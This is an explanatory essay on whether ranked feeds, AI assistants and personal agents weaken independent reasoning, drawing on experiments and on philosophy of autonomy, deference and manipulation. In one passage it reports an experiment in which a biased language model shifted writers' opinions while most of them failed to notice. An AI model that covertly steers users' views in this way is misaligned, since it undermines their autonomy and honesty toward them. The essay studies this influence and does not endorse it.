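# Independent Reasoning Under Recommendation Algorithms and AI Assistants

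## Feeds, assistants and the decisions they influence

Many people use recommendation algorithms and AI assistants every day when deciding what to believe and what to do. A recommendation algorithm picks which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. The most familiar example is the ranked feed on a social media site. An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, answers requests in ordinary language. Both are forms of decision support, which includes any system that supplies information, options, arguments or advice to the person making a decision. A railway timetable is also decision support, but it is the same for every passenger and its purpose is obvious. Feeds and assistants tailor their output to each user, who usually cannot tell how it was selected or whose purposes it serves.

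Critics worry that recommendation feeds and AI assistants could weaken independent reasoning. People reason independently when they weigh the reasons themselves and reach judgements they can stand behind, even if others supplied the information or the questions. This worry is hard to assess without knowing roughly what the software does.

### How feeds and assistants work

Social media sites once showed users a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Most now use an algorithm to rank posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of feed on X, formerly Twitter, where users could still choose between them in 2023. X's algorithmic feed added posts from accounts the user did not follow, moved some posts up and hid others. It was also the default, and 76% of participants were already using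 it when they joined the study.

To rank posts this way, the software first uses a statistical model trained on past behaviour to predict how likely the user is to click on, reply to, share or keep watching each post that might appear. It then combines those predictions into a score for each post, using a formula whose weights differ between platforms, and sorts the posts by score. Whatever the user does next becomes data for the next round of predictions.

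Suppose a city is about to vote on a rent cap, and either of two posts about it could appear first in someone's feed. The model predicts a 1% chance of a reply to an economist's explanation and a 6% chance of a reply to a landlord's furious complaint. If the score weights replies heavily, the landlord's post appears first. Nobody at the company needs to hold a view about rent caps for this to happen, and none of the three steps requires checking whether either post is true.

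An AI assistant writes new text for each request, whereas a feed selects from things other people have made. The assistant is built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next fragment. Developers then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to respond helpfully to requests. Many assistants can also search the web or read a user's documents.

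The difference matters when someone has a decision to make, such as which health insurance plan to buy. A woman's feed may show her a stranger's story about a refused claim, which leaves her thinking about refused claims rather than monthly premiums. The feed has influenced what she notices, but she still has to reason her way to a choice. If she describes her circumstances to an assistant and asks which plan to buy, it may give her the relevant considerations, a view of how much each one matters, and a recommendation. The assistant has then done the reasoning, or at least produced something that can substitute for it.

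Feeds and assistants partly overlap. Posts contain arguments, so a feed can give someone a ready-made case for a conclusion, and an assistant selects as well as reasons, since every answer leaves things out. Search engines now fall somewhere between the two because they show AI summaries, which *Digital 2026 Mid-Year Global Update Report* (Kemp, 2026) calls "already inescapable at the top of Google search results". Still, a person can read a feed for an hour without getting an answer to any question of their own, while an assistant will usually give one in seconds.

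### From answers to actions

In the autumn of 2026 two large companies began selling or giving away assistants that also carry out the decision, which the industry calls personal agents. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched Muse on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Muse books, buys and negotiates on the user's behalf (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). People who connect it to their email, documents and bank accounts can have it fill in forms, make reservations and pay bills, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026).

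OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots. The user gives a Dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and it then works in the background, contacting the user when it needs attention or more detail (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Depending on which accounts the user has given it access to, a Dot can browse the web, send emails or make purchases. OpenAI at first offered Dots only with its more expensive subscriptions. On 2 December it extended them to people paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

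With an agent, the woman choosing insurance could ask for good cover under a certain price, go to work, and come home to a completed enrolment form awaiting her approval. She would only set the goal and approve the result. The approval step protects her from a purchase she never agreed to, but it may not make her think about the plan, particularly if she approves a dozen things a day. An agent that makes unprompted suggestions may also be the reason she is reconsidering her insurance at all. Whether its suggestions would serve her or the company behind it depends on incentives.

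### How many people this concerns

The newest worldwide estimates come from *Digital 2027*, a report by the marketing firms We Are Social and Meltwater. MarketingNews summarised it in October in *La inteligencia artificial ya llega al 39% de la población mundial* (2026). The report estimates that social media has 5.81 billion user identities, equivalent to 69.9% of the world's population, and that generative AI tools have 3.24 billion monthly users, or 38.9%, up by about 1.2 billion in a year. The average internet user spends 19 hours and 18 minutes a week on social media and video platforms.

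These totals are closer to upper limits than to exact counts of people. Kemp, who estimated in April that generative AI had 2.42 billion users, warns that neither the social media figure nor the AI figure necessarily represents unique human beings. Someone with a private account and a work account may count twice. Companies' own figures are narrower but also show widespread use. In early December, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews's Chinese-language report *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The company had announced 900 million in February. Personal agents have far fewer users so far. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that Muse had gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada after a month and a half.

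Kemp cites a survey by the research company GWI of more than 240,000 people aged 16 and over in 54 large economies. Among those who used AI, 58.8% did so to find information and 37.8% to get advice on problems. Advice was popular in every age group, though the survey does not show how many people followed the advice they got. MarketingNews reports that adults online are still 74% more likely to use a search engine than an AI platform to research products or companies.

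### What could go wrong with a decision

Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against before settling on a belief or a course of action. It can be brief, and it can involve other people. A couple arguing over two flats are deliberating, and so is a juror who changes her mind halfway through a trial. Nobody deliberates about everything, because it would take too long. This section is about decisions that deserve some deliberation, and software that shapes that deliberation or makes it seem unnecessary.

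Harm to "thinking" can mean different things, which discussions of the subject often fail to separate. One is harm to the quality of a decision. If the woman's new plan does not cover the asthma medicine she takes every day, she has decided badly by her own standards, whoever did the reasoning. Decision quality is fairly easy for researchers to measure when a question has a known answer, and much harder when it does not.

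If the assistant picks the best plan on the market for her, but the only reason she can give for choosing it is that the assistant recommended it, the choice is good but only weakly her own. She does not know that she accepted a high excess in return for a low premium, so she has never considered whether she minds. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have thought through for a judgement to count as their own, and a judgement reached by following a trusted adviser can surely qualify. Accuracy scores do not measure this kind of loss, so a researcher has to ask people for their reasons, or see whether their view holds up when they meet an objection.

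Help with a decision can also affect how well people decide later. Next year's insurance plans will be different, and comparing them takes skills that people keep partly through practice. *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes an American-British study of 1,222 people who worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension exercises. AI tools improved their performance in the short term, but when the tools were no longer available, those who had used them got worse results and were less willing to keep trying. AI help can therefore improve people's answers while leaving them less able to produce good ones later. These exercises differ from choosing insurance, however, and even more from choosing a career or a candidate.

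A tool that is always available makes up for lost ability better in arithmetic than in advice. Few people now regret being slow at long division, and a calculator is practically never wrong. An assistant, however, can misread someone's circumstances, and catching the mistake takes largely the same skill that the person has stopped using.

Reducing one of these harms can increase another. A student whose tutor refuses to give the answer may write a worse essay this week but reason better by the summer. An experiment that measures only one of the three harms can therefore make the same assistant look beneficial or harmful, depending on which harm it measures.

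### How to read the experiments

If heavy users of assistants score lower than light users on a test of critical thinking, that does not show that assistants caused the difference. People who already find reasoning laborious may turn to assistants more often. Another factor, such as age, could also influence both AI use and test scores. In the GWI survey, 89.4% of internet users aged 16 to 24 had used AI in the past month, against fewer than half of those over 65. Any test on which young and old people score differently would therefore show a correlation with AI use, even if AI had no effect on scores.

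To measure the effect of an assistant or a ranked feed, researchers can randomly assign some people to get it and others to a control group, which gets something else. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, education, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is an effect of what they received. That effect is relative to the control condition, so finding that an assistant is better than no help doesn't show that it is better than a search engine.

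Studies measure their outcomes on all sorts of scales, so researchers often convert the results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

If exam marks have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points and tutoring raises the average from 60 to 62, the effect is 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD lifts someone from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. An effect of 0.5 SD lifts them to about the 69th, and 1 SD to about the 84th.

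Gauthier and colleagues paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised a combined measure of engagement by a modest 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who switched would be more engaged than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Of those who switched, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

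Researchers express the uncertainty in such estimates as a 95% confidence interval, a range from a procedure that captures the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For the 0.14 SD rise, the interval ran from 0.03 to 0.25, so the effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate, but is probably not zero. For people who moved off the algorithmic feed, engagement fell by 0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.01. Since that range includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the move had no effect, but the interval more or less rules out a large one.

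Participants in experiments of this kind don't always follow instructions. On X, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time. Gauthier and colleagues compared people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they stuck to it, which preserves the benefit of random assignment but tends to understate the feed's effect on those who actually use it. People also drop out, and if one condition drives away a particular sort of person, the groups are no longer comparable. On X, those who had to change feeds left slightly more often (22.7% against 20.9%), and the researchers checked that this did not account for their results. Finally, an average effect of 0.1 SD may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way.

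A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would be barely noticeable in one person, but it could matter across billions of users if it lasts and also occurs in people outside the study. Seven weeks is too short to establish what ten years of use would do. Changing a few thousand people's feeds also can't establish what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once and politicians and newspapers adapted.

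With those limits in mind, we can examine the evidence on whether ranked feeds and AI assistants weaken independent reasoning, and whether designers can build assistants that strengthen it by helping people reflect and argue without choosing for them.

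## What it means to reason independently

Reasoning independently means weighing the reasons oneself. This doesn't guarantee the right answer, since a voter who carefully studies the figures on the city's rent cap may still go wrong if the council published bad ones. Nor does a right answer show that someone reasoned, because a voter who tosses a coin may pick the better policy. Independent reasoning also doesn't require originality. Someone who works through the arguments and ends up agreeing with all the neighbours has reasoned independently, while a contrarian who rejects whatever the neighbours believe has not, because their beliefs still determine the contrarian's.

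Having many options does little by itself to make a person's reasoning independent. Someone with sixty insurance plans to choose from can take the one at the top of the page, while someone choosing between two candidates can think hard about both. A person can also reason independently with help, though it is hard to say at what point the judgement becomes the helper's.

### Losing agency or losing autonomy

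The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus argues in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025) that AI confronts people with a dilemma. They want both agency, the ability to take effective means to their ends, and autonomy, which for Koralus means owning one's judgements about what is true and what to do. If they refuse AI help, they may lose agency, because they continually face more choices than they can handle and often compete with others who accept the help. But accepting it may reduce their autonomy, as the priorities that determine where they end up become less and less their own.

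The more useful AI's help is, the more it threatens autonomy. Koralus observed in a lecture, published as the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor’s Colloquium on AI* (2026), that people gain more productivity the higher up their chain of judgement they bring in AI. A baker might first have an assistant write to her suppliers, then let it choose them, and eventually ask it what the bakery should sell, saving more time with each step. At some point, Koralus says, what looks like her judgement is no longer hers, and she has switched on a kind of "autocomplete for life", a phrase he takes from Brendan McCord.

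The dilemma of whether to rely on an assistant is harder in some parts of life than in others. A baker whose competitor uses an assistant may have to use one too or close. Voters don't face that competition, because a ballot counts the same whether or not an assistant helped to fill it in. They do face complicated questions, so they also have a reason to want help, but they are under much less pressure to take it from the fastest source.

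Koralus thinks that using AI to nudge people towards their own good on a mass scale would destroy their autonomy. He looks instead for a kind of influence that can change people's minds about almost anything while leaving their views their own.

### Judgements that survive questions

His model is philosophical discussion, and his main example comes from introductory philosophy courses. Many students start out thinking that knowledge is justified true belief. Then someone asks them about a person who looks at a watch at noon, sees that it shows noon, and believes it, unaware that the watch is broken. The belief is true, and looking at a watch is normally a good reason for it. Most students decide that the person doesn't know the time, so they give up their definition. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who published such counterexamples in 1963.

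When a teacher's question leads a student to change her mind, the new view is still her own. She would have had just as much reason to change her mind if she had thought of the question herself.

Koralus explains why with the idea of erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "about questions"). A person's judgement is in erotetic equilibrium if, by her own standards, she would still hold it whichever questions she considered from an appropriate range. The student's old definition was not in equilibrium, because one good question overturned it. Koralus thinks people naturally aim for this state when they reason. If a question from outside helps someone towards it, the result is her own, whether the question came from Socrates or from an AI system.

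The definition concerns what would happen if the questions came up, so a judgement can qualify even if nobody has ever questioned it. Anyone who tried to test every belief against every question would end in scepticism or paralysis, so Koralus asks people only to seek equilibrium "weakly". At a minimum, when a question arises that would change their view, they must respond to it.

For the rest, they can arrange their surroundings so that easy answers tend to be good ones. In Koralus's example, someone who has stocked a fridge with care can decide what to eat by looking inside, and would probably stand by the choice after considering their health or whether to go shopping instead. If the fridge holds mostly cake and champagne, they will choose a dinner they would reject on reflection. A ranked feed is like a fridge that someone else restocks every night with more of whatever the owner took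 the day before.

An independent reasoner also doesn't have to consider every possible question. A chemist doesn't have to rule out an evil demon that falsifies her readings before she publishes. A man enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to wonder whether there is better company elsewhere, or to go looking for it. If someone showed it to him, though, he would be irrational to deny that it was better.

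Questions can mislead, too. A sophist, who argues to win, may ask exactly what a philosopher would ask. Koralus says that only the aim of the conversation distinguishes them, and concludes that a system can support people's truth-seeking only if it is in some sense seeking the truth as well. In the lecture he wondered whether AI might need considerable autonomy to protect ours. That seems to go beyond what his definition requires. If a view would survive every appropriate question, it is hard to see why it matters that a sophist prompted it. The questioner's aim matters mainly because it affects which questions he leaves out. A mattress salesman, for example, can ask a dozen fair questions and omit the one that would persuade the customer not to buy.

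### Competence and values in one field

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines autonomy one field at a time, because a person can lose it in diagnosing patients, for example, and keep it everywhere else. It divides this domain-specific autonomy into skilled competence and authentic value-formation. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements in the field, including a sense of when to doubt. A radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding their breath during a scan knows that the image will be inaccurate. People who use AI systems often get no such warning that a particular output is bad, so they cannot tell when to rely on the system and when to think harder.

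Authentic value-formation is the capacity to form values and preferences that are one's own. Suppose a hiring manager uses software to cut 250 applicants to the five or six she will interview. If the software is biased, she may act against her own commitment to fairness without knowing it. Years of such shortlists might also change her idea of a good candidate. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about these gradual changes because they are harder to detect and undo. Their modest condition is that she must be able, at least in principle, to become aware of the change. Otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her deepest commitments.

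An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues offers evidence that people can fail to notice when an AI assistant influences their views. Participants wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one side. They were more likely than a control group to express the side it was biased towards, both in their posts and when asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it went against it. The experiment covered a single writing session, so it cannot show that anyone's values changed permanently.

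This exposes a gap in Koralus's account. He relies on the person's own standards, which an assistant may have altered. The hiring manager could then question her shortlist in every way she can think of and still approve it, because she now judges it by standards she absorbed from the software. Awareness of how values were acquired cannot be all that makes them a person's own either, since people pick up many of their values in childhood without noticing and may rightly call them their own. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers agree on little about what makes a change of values authentic.

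### Trust as part of autonomy

Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, gives other people a much larger role. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief.) She starts from the fact that people cannot show that their own senses, memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, so everyone has to begin by trusting themselves. Since other people's faculties are basically like their own, consistency requires them to place some trust in others too. Some of those others are more likely to be right about a given subject, and a person who reflects conscientiously will recognise this and adopt their beliefs. Zagzebski concludes that believing on authority is "not only compatible with autonomy, but follows from it".

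Zagzebski also holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, which philosophers call pre-emption. Such deference makes sense when the person judges that it is more likely than working the matter out herself to give her a true belief, or one that will survive her own conscientious reflection. Survival under reflection is close to what Koralus means by equilibrium, but Zagzebski expects people to reach it largely by trusting the right others.

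Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, finds this too subjective because people who do their best can still trust the wrong guru, just as someone can try hard to be honest and fail. He defines the virtue as making objectively good judgements about when to rely on one's own thinking and when to rely on other people's, acting on those judgements, and doing so out of love of the truth. He describes two characters who lack it: the Maverick, who takes nobody's word for anything and so knows very little, and the Codependent, who defers to others about nearly everything, including whom to defer to.

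### A calculator, a satnav, a doctor and a vote

A calculator does not harm independence on any of these accounts. Its answers hold up under any sensible questioning, and the user can check them on paper. Regular users get worse at mental arithmetic, but Buijsman and colleagues regard that as far less serious than losing control of one's decisions or values, since giving up skill at one task often helps people reach their larger goals. The user still has to know which calculation to do. A loan of £10,000 at 6% costs about £193 a month over five years or £146 a month over seven, but the longer loan costs roughly £670 more in total. A borrower who calculates only the monthly payments will get correct answers and could still miss the extra cost.

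Satellite navigation goes a step further, because it recommends an action. Zagzebski says it can be an authority even though there is no person to trust. Pre-emption suits it well, since a driver in a strange city who averages the satnav's directions with her own hunches will get lost. But she chose the destination, and she soon finds out if the route was bad. The route also depends on an assumption about what she wants, usually the fastest journey, and a driver who would rather go along the coast needs to notice that assumption before she can reject it. Losing the ability to read a map matters only if she sometimes drives where the satnav doesn't work.

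Facts and values are easier to distinguish when a patient consults a doctor. A woman with a bad knee has good reason to accept her surgeon's estimate of how likely an operation is to succeed. Whether the operation is worth three months of recovery, when she could put up with the pain and carry on gardening, depends on things she knows better than the surgeon does. If she accepts the surgeon's estimate and decides the rest herself, she has lost no autonomy, even if she knows little about anatomy. She may also know something medically relevant that the surgeon doesn't, such as a bad reaction to an anaesthetic years ago abroad.

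The hardest case is the voter who asks an assistant about the rent cap, gets the correct answer and votes accordingly, but doesn't understand why the answer is correct. Matheson's *Why Think for Yourself?* explains why understanding matters even to someone who cares only about the truth. Matheson imagines a man called Bill who believes, on a reliable source's word, that butter is healthier than margarine. Bill then hears that a particular set of studies was seriously flawed. His source relied on those studies, but Bill doesn't know that, so he has no idea whether to change his mind. The voter would be in the same position if a study of rent caps in other cities were discredited the week before the vote. His answer might still hold up against the new evidence, but he could not tell, and he may abandon a correct view the first time someone asks him why he holds it.

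A voter is also deciding partly on values, because a rent cap helps some people at the expense of others. Most people think it fine to take a mechanic's word about a gearbox, but many feel uneasy about taking someone's word on what is right. Testimony cannot give people moral understanding, and this explains the unease better than the idea that everyone has equal access to moral truth. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* contains a good reply to that idea: everyone could in principle learn to repair cars too, and people who haven't learned are still right to defer to mechanics. Even Zagzebski, who thinks people can reasonably take moral beliefs on authority, accepts that testimony cannot give them moral understanding.

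A voter doesn't have to master twenty ballot measures. Following a tenants' union whose record and aims he knows can be reasonable. But unlike the patient, who will find out whether her knee improves, he may never learn whether the union was right about the cap. He therefore has less chance to correct misplaced trust, and more reason to know at least the main arguments.

### The case against independence as an ideal

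Nearly everything people know, including their own date of birth, rests on someone else's word. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that pursuing epistemic autonomy across the board would leave him with "uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". Matheson describes the difficulty as a conflict between autonomy and the love of truth. For example, a woman studying nutrition might hear from a chemist friend that the formula of caffeine is C₈H₁₀N₄O₂. She could try to work it out from measurements, but she would probably get them wrong. Almost any question can be answered better by someone other than the person asking, so a person who really wanted the truth would apparently just find someone better placed and stop thinking. In a later book, *Why It's OK Not to Think for Yourself* (2023), Matheson argues that taking other people's word is often best.

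This is a strong argument against self-reliance, but Koralus, Zagzebski and Matheson don't recommend it. Matheson contrasts thinking for oneself with mere deference, which is believing something solely because someone said so. A person can think for herself while relying on others for evidence or for the training to assess it. She can even accept the expert's answer and still work through the question, gaining understanding if she succeeds. Even if she fails, she will at least know what the experts are arguing about, and failing does her little harm as long as she keeps their answer.

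A person can also reason her way to deference. The usual argument for deferring is based on track records. Suppose an adviser gets 95% of yes-or-no questions right, a layperson gets 70% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions they will disagree on about 32, and the adviser will be right on 28 or 29 of those. If the layperson overrules the adviser at every disagreement, she will still get only 70% of the questions right. She should overrule the adviser only when something about the particular question makes her more likely to be right.

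*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out when that might be. He thinks people should defer strongly by default to an AI system that has proved more reliable than they are, but should add its output to their own reasons rather than replace them. They should hold back or reconsider if the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, if the system shows bias or keeps making the same errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence the system plausibly didn't consider. In any of these cases, the 95% may no longer apply. A patient who remembers her reaction to the anaesthetic has evidence the system plausibly didn't consider, but she can use it only if she still weighs her own reasons. Under Zagzebski's pre-emption, she could more easily discard that memory.

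But the person has to recognise the exception. Lange warns that users may wrongly assume a successful system has already taken their own reasons into account. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, describes a related problem with chatbots. Someone using a page of search results has to compare sources and decide which to believe. A chatbot can search, filter and explain in one fluent answer, so the user may rely on it to decide whom to trust as well as to find the information. A user who does this is close to being Matheson's Codependent, possibly without meaning to.

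The objection shows that people need not work everything out for themselves, but they should still have some grounds of their own for trusting a particular source on a particular subject. Those grounds can be fairly rough, such as how the source's past advice turned out or whether an unconnected source agrees. An assistant's assurance that it is reliable doesn't count, because it isn't an independent check.

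### Who decides which questions are appropriate?

Koralus's account depends on an "appropriate" range of questions, and he concedes that nobody can settle that range completely. Any inquiry into which questions count would need boundaries of its own, and those would be open to question too. In practice, he leaves the choice to communities that seek the truth. They build what he calls inquiry complexes, structured sets of questions that a sound judgement on a subject should survive. Philosophers who disagree about nearly everything can still agree that an essay has dealt with the right issues. A landlord and a tenant might likewise agree that anyone with a view on the rent cap should have considered how it would affect the building of new flats and what would happen to current tenants without the cap.

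Koralus wants people to choose which communities' questions their AI systems draw on, with the systems competing and no central authority. This works less well for someone whose community has taught her not to ask questions. Matheson discusses Oshana's example of Harriet, a homemaker who is content to be subservient because the people around her have reinforced her belief that she is inferior to her husband. That belief may hold up under every question her community thinks worth asking, and if she were free to choose any community, she would probably choose her own.

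Communities can correct themselves to some extent. Zagzebski admits that powerful people who lead a community's reflection are strongly biased towards keeping their power, and she holds that communities must listen to outside critics and internal dissenters. Harriet's trust in her community would fail Matheson's objective standard, however sincere it was. But somebody has to apply such a standard, and a company or ministry with the power to declare that people's convictions are not really their own would threaten autonomy more than most AI assistants do.

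Weak seeking is a partial solution. If people must respond to questions that arise, a community cannot declare a question inappropriate merely because the answer would be inconvenient. Once Harriet asks whether she is inferior, she must be free to pursue the question, and her contentment is no longer a reason to drop it. But weak seeking doesn't help with questions that never occur to her. An assistant could raise those questions, or it could help her plan dinners for years without raising them, and at present its developer has more control over this than Harriet or her community does.

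## Nudging, persuasion and manipulation

Developers influence users when they decide which questions an assistant raises, and employers influence employees when they design a pension form. How the influence works partly determines whether the resulting judgement is still the person's own.

A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can explain its possible benefits and risks, then leave him to weigh them. This is persuasion in the narrow sense, which means changing someone's mind by giving them reasons they can assess. She can also influence him through her wording. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Both figures give the same information, so a surgeon who mentions survival because it gets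 more consent is relying on something besides the reasons she gives.

Her choice of wording is a nudge, a change in how options appear that predictably alters people's choices without removing any option. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They call the setting in which people choose "choice architecture", which includes the order of a menu, the wording of a form, and what happens to people who don't fill it in. Steering is narrower because it means shaping the presentation so that people tend towards an outcome the designer has picked, whereas a nudge in Sunstein's sense can be accidental.

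If the surgeon said she would stop treating the patient unless he agreed, she would be coercing him, because he would have no acceptable alternative. Manipulation falls somewhere between persuasion and coercion. For example, she might exaggerate the danger of waiting, or let him see how upset she will be if he refuses. Most people would call both tactics manipulative, but only the exaggeration deceives him, and philosophers have had trouble saying what the two have in common.

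### What makes influence manipulative

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person is not conscious of and could not easily become aware of. Someone who knows that a friend is trying to change her mind can take that into account like any other fact, so the decision remains hers. She can't do this if the attempt is hidden. The definition also separates manipulation from coercion, since a mugger's victim knows why she is handing over her purse. Exploiting a weakness, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, is a common way to manipulate people, but under this definition it counts as manipulation only if the influence is hidden.

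Defining manipulation as hidden influence doesn't easily account for cases in which the target can see the tactic. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example of a guilt trip from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. His tactic is obvious, but she cancels the trip anyway. In Klenk's own example, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how and why the adverts reached her, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

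Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that the father coerced his daughter if she couldn't resist him, and that if she could, she knowingly acted on a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a manipulator is no longer manipulating his victim once she recognizes what he is doing, even if he still gets his way. Klenk objects that whether a car salesman is manipulating a customer should depend on what the salesman does, not on how alert the customer is. He also worries that policymakers who accept the account will find it easier to educate the public than to restrain companies.

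Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates another person if he aims to make her do, think or feel something and does not care whether his method shows her any reasons for it, even if such reasons exist. A salesman who sincerely believes that a car suits a customer still manipulates her if he would have used the same line even if it revealed nothing about the car.

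This definition covers the baby adverts, but it also covers a man who wears his best suit to a job interview without wondering whether the suit gives anyone a reason to hire him. Klenk accepts that parents who coax small children often count as manipulators, because he wants a neutral term and asks separately when manipulation is wrong. The guilt trip is a harder case for him. The father thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty, and if he believes that her guilt would show her a real reason to stay at home, he isn't careless about her reasons, yet Klenk counts him as a manipulator.

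Other definitions have similar gaps. Defining manipulation as trickery covers Iago's lies but not a teenager who openly nags for a phone. The teenager does count if manipulation is defined as pressure, but Iago's lies are then hard to fit in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers now doubt that any definition will work. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is enough to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether they are right to object. For a feed or an assistant, that means asking whether it gives people reasons, how it arranges their options, whether it exploits a weakness and whether it hides its attempt to influence them. A single message can do all of these.

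### Sunstein's defence of nudging

Sunstein thinks that objections to nudging in general have little force, because nobody can avoid it. Koralus examines the argument as it appears in Sunstein's 2016 book *The Ethics of Influence*. It runs roughly like this:

1. Every choice comes with some presentation.
2. The presentation affects what people choose.
3. So nudging is unavoidable.
4. So nobody can reasonably object to nudging as such, but only to nudges that have bad ends, lack transparency or manipulate people.

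A workplace pension shows why this is persuasive. The employer has to either enrol new staff who never return the form or leave them out of the scheme. It could require everyone to answer before starting work, but that forces people to deal with paperwork they would rather leave, and the order of the two boxes might still sway a few of them.

Every choice is presented in some way, but it is less clear that presentation always affects the choice. Koralus points out that systematic framing effects are hard to find, and that many choices can be framed in plenty of equivalent ways with about the same results. Experience can also weaken an effect. People tend to want more money for something they own than they would pay to get it, but this gap shrinks among people with trading experience. A canteen manager has to put something at eye level, but she isn't nudging her regulars if they buy the same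 lunch however she arranges the food.

A defender of Sunstein can reply that some choices still need defaults, because nobody has enough attention to make every decision actively. Koralus finds this "entirely plausible". Presentation therefore matters for defaults, which Sunstein considers the most obvious and important nudges, even if it doesn't affect many other choices.

Koralus next objects that an unplanned setting is not a designed one. Sunstein uses "choice architecture" so broadly that it covers a sunny day, a gust of wind and "a full (and romantic) moon". Koralus answers that one could just as well call uncharted rainforest "garden architecture" and conclude that gardening is inevitable. People always choose in some setting, but it doesn't follow that somebody must design the setting to influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with a man on a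 packed underground train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

Sunstein sees no relevant difference between a setting that evolved and one that a planner designed. He calls the distinction between acts and omissions "possibly incoherent". If it is, a government that leaves a harmful default in place is as responsible as one that creates it. Koralus replies that a liberal government needs the distinction, whether or not individuals do, because it must leave people free to do many things that it may not do itself. For example, it may not promote a religion, but it must let churches do so.

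Sunstein's more modest reply is harder to answer. Even a state that leaves nearly everything to markets and custom has to make laws, and those laws contain defaults. For example, the legislature must decide who inherits when someone dies without a will. It can copy what most people write in their wills, or it can try to change where people's money goes. Sunstein's argument shows that the state must pick some rule, but it doesn't justify using the rule to change people's behaviour.

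Koralus's remaining objection is that a nudge can preserve a habit of accepting what is offered, even if it has good ends and everyone knows about it. Until the 1990s, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a salary-linked pension that required few decisions, so it made sense to take what they were given. After pension reforms, the same habit left people unprepared. Enrolling them by default in an index fund, which holds a broad range of shares at low cost, helps with the immediate problem but preserves the habit. If index funds became a bad choice, these employees would have had no practice in noticing. Koralus credits markets and science with a great capacity to correct themselves because many people try different things and learn from the results, whereas a central default applies one view of the world to everybody.

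Sunstein grants that a tradition may have survived because it helps people, but he denies that unplanned orders reliably promote welfare or autonomy. Defaults also have a benefit by Koralus's own standards, because an employee who needn't study fund charges has more attention for things she would rather learn. Koralus offers no data showing that people with default pensions get worse at planning, so the harm is a conjecture. Even so, it is enough to show that the argument's last step fails, because an employer with good intentions and a clear letter could still leave its staff less able to look after their money, and that would be a reasonable objection to the nudge.

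### Whether nudges work

Sunstein's argument and most of the worries about it assume that nudges have a noticeable effect. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 67th percentile.

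The average effect of nudges in published studies can be too high if studies that find no effect go unpublished. Suppose forty teams test a nudge that has no effect. By chance, about one of them will get a statistically significant result in its favour. If only that team publishes, readers will see only evidence that the nudge works. Statisticians can look for signs of this publication bias, such as small studies reporting larger effects than big ones, and estimate what the average would be without it.

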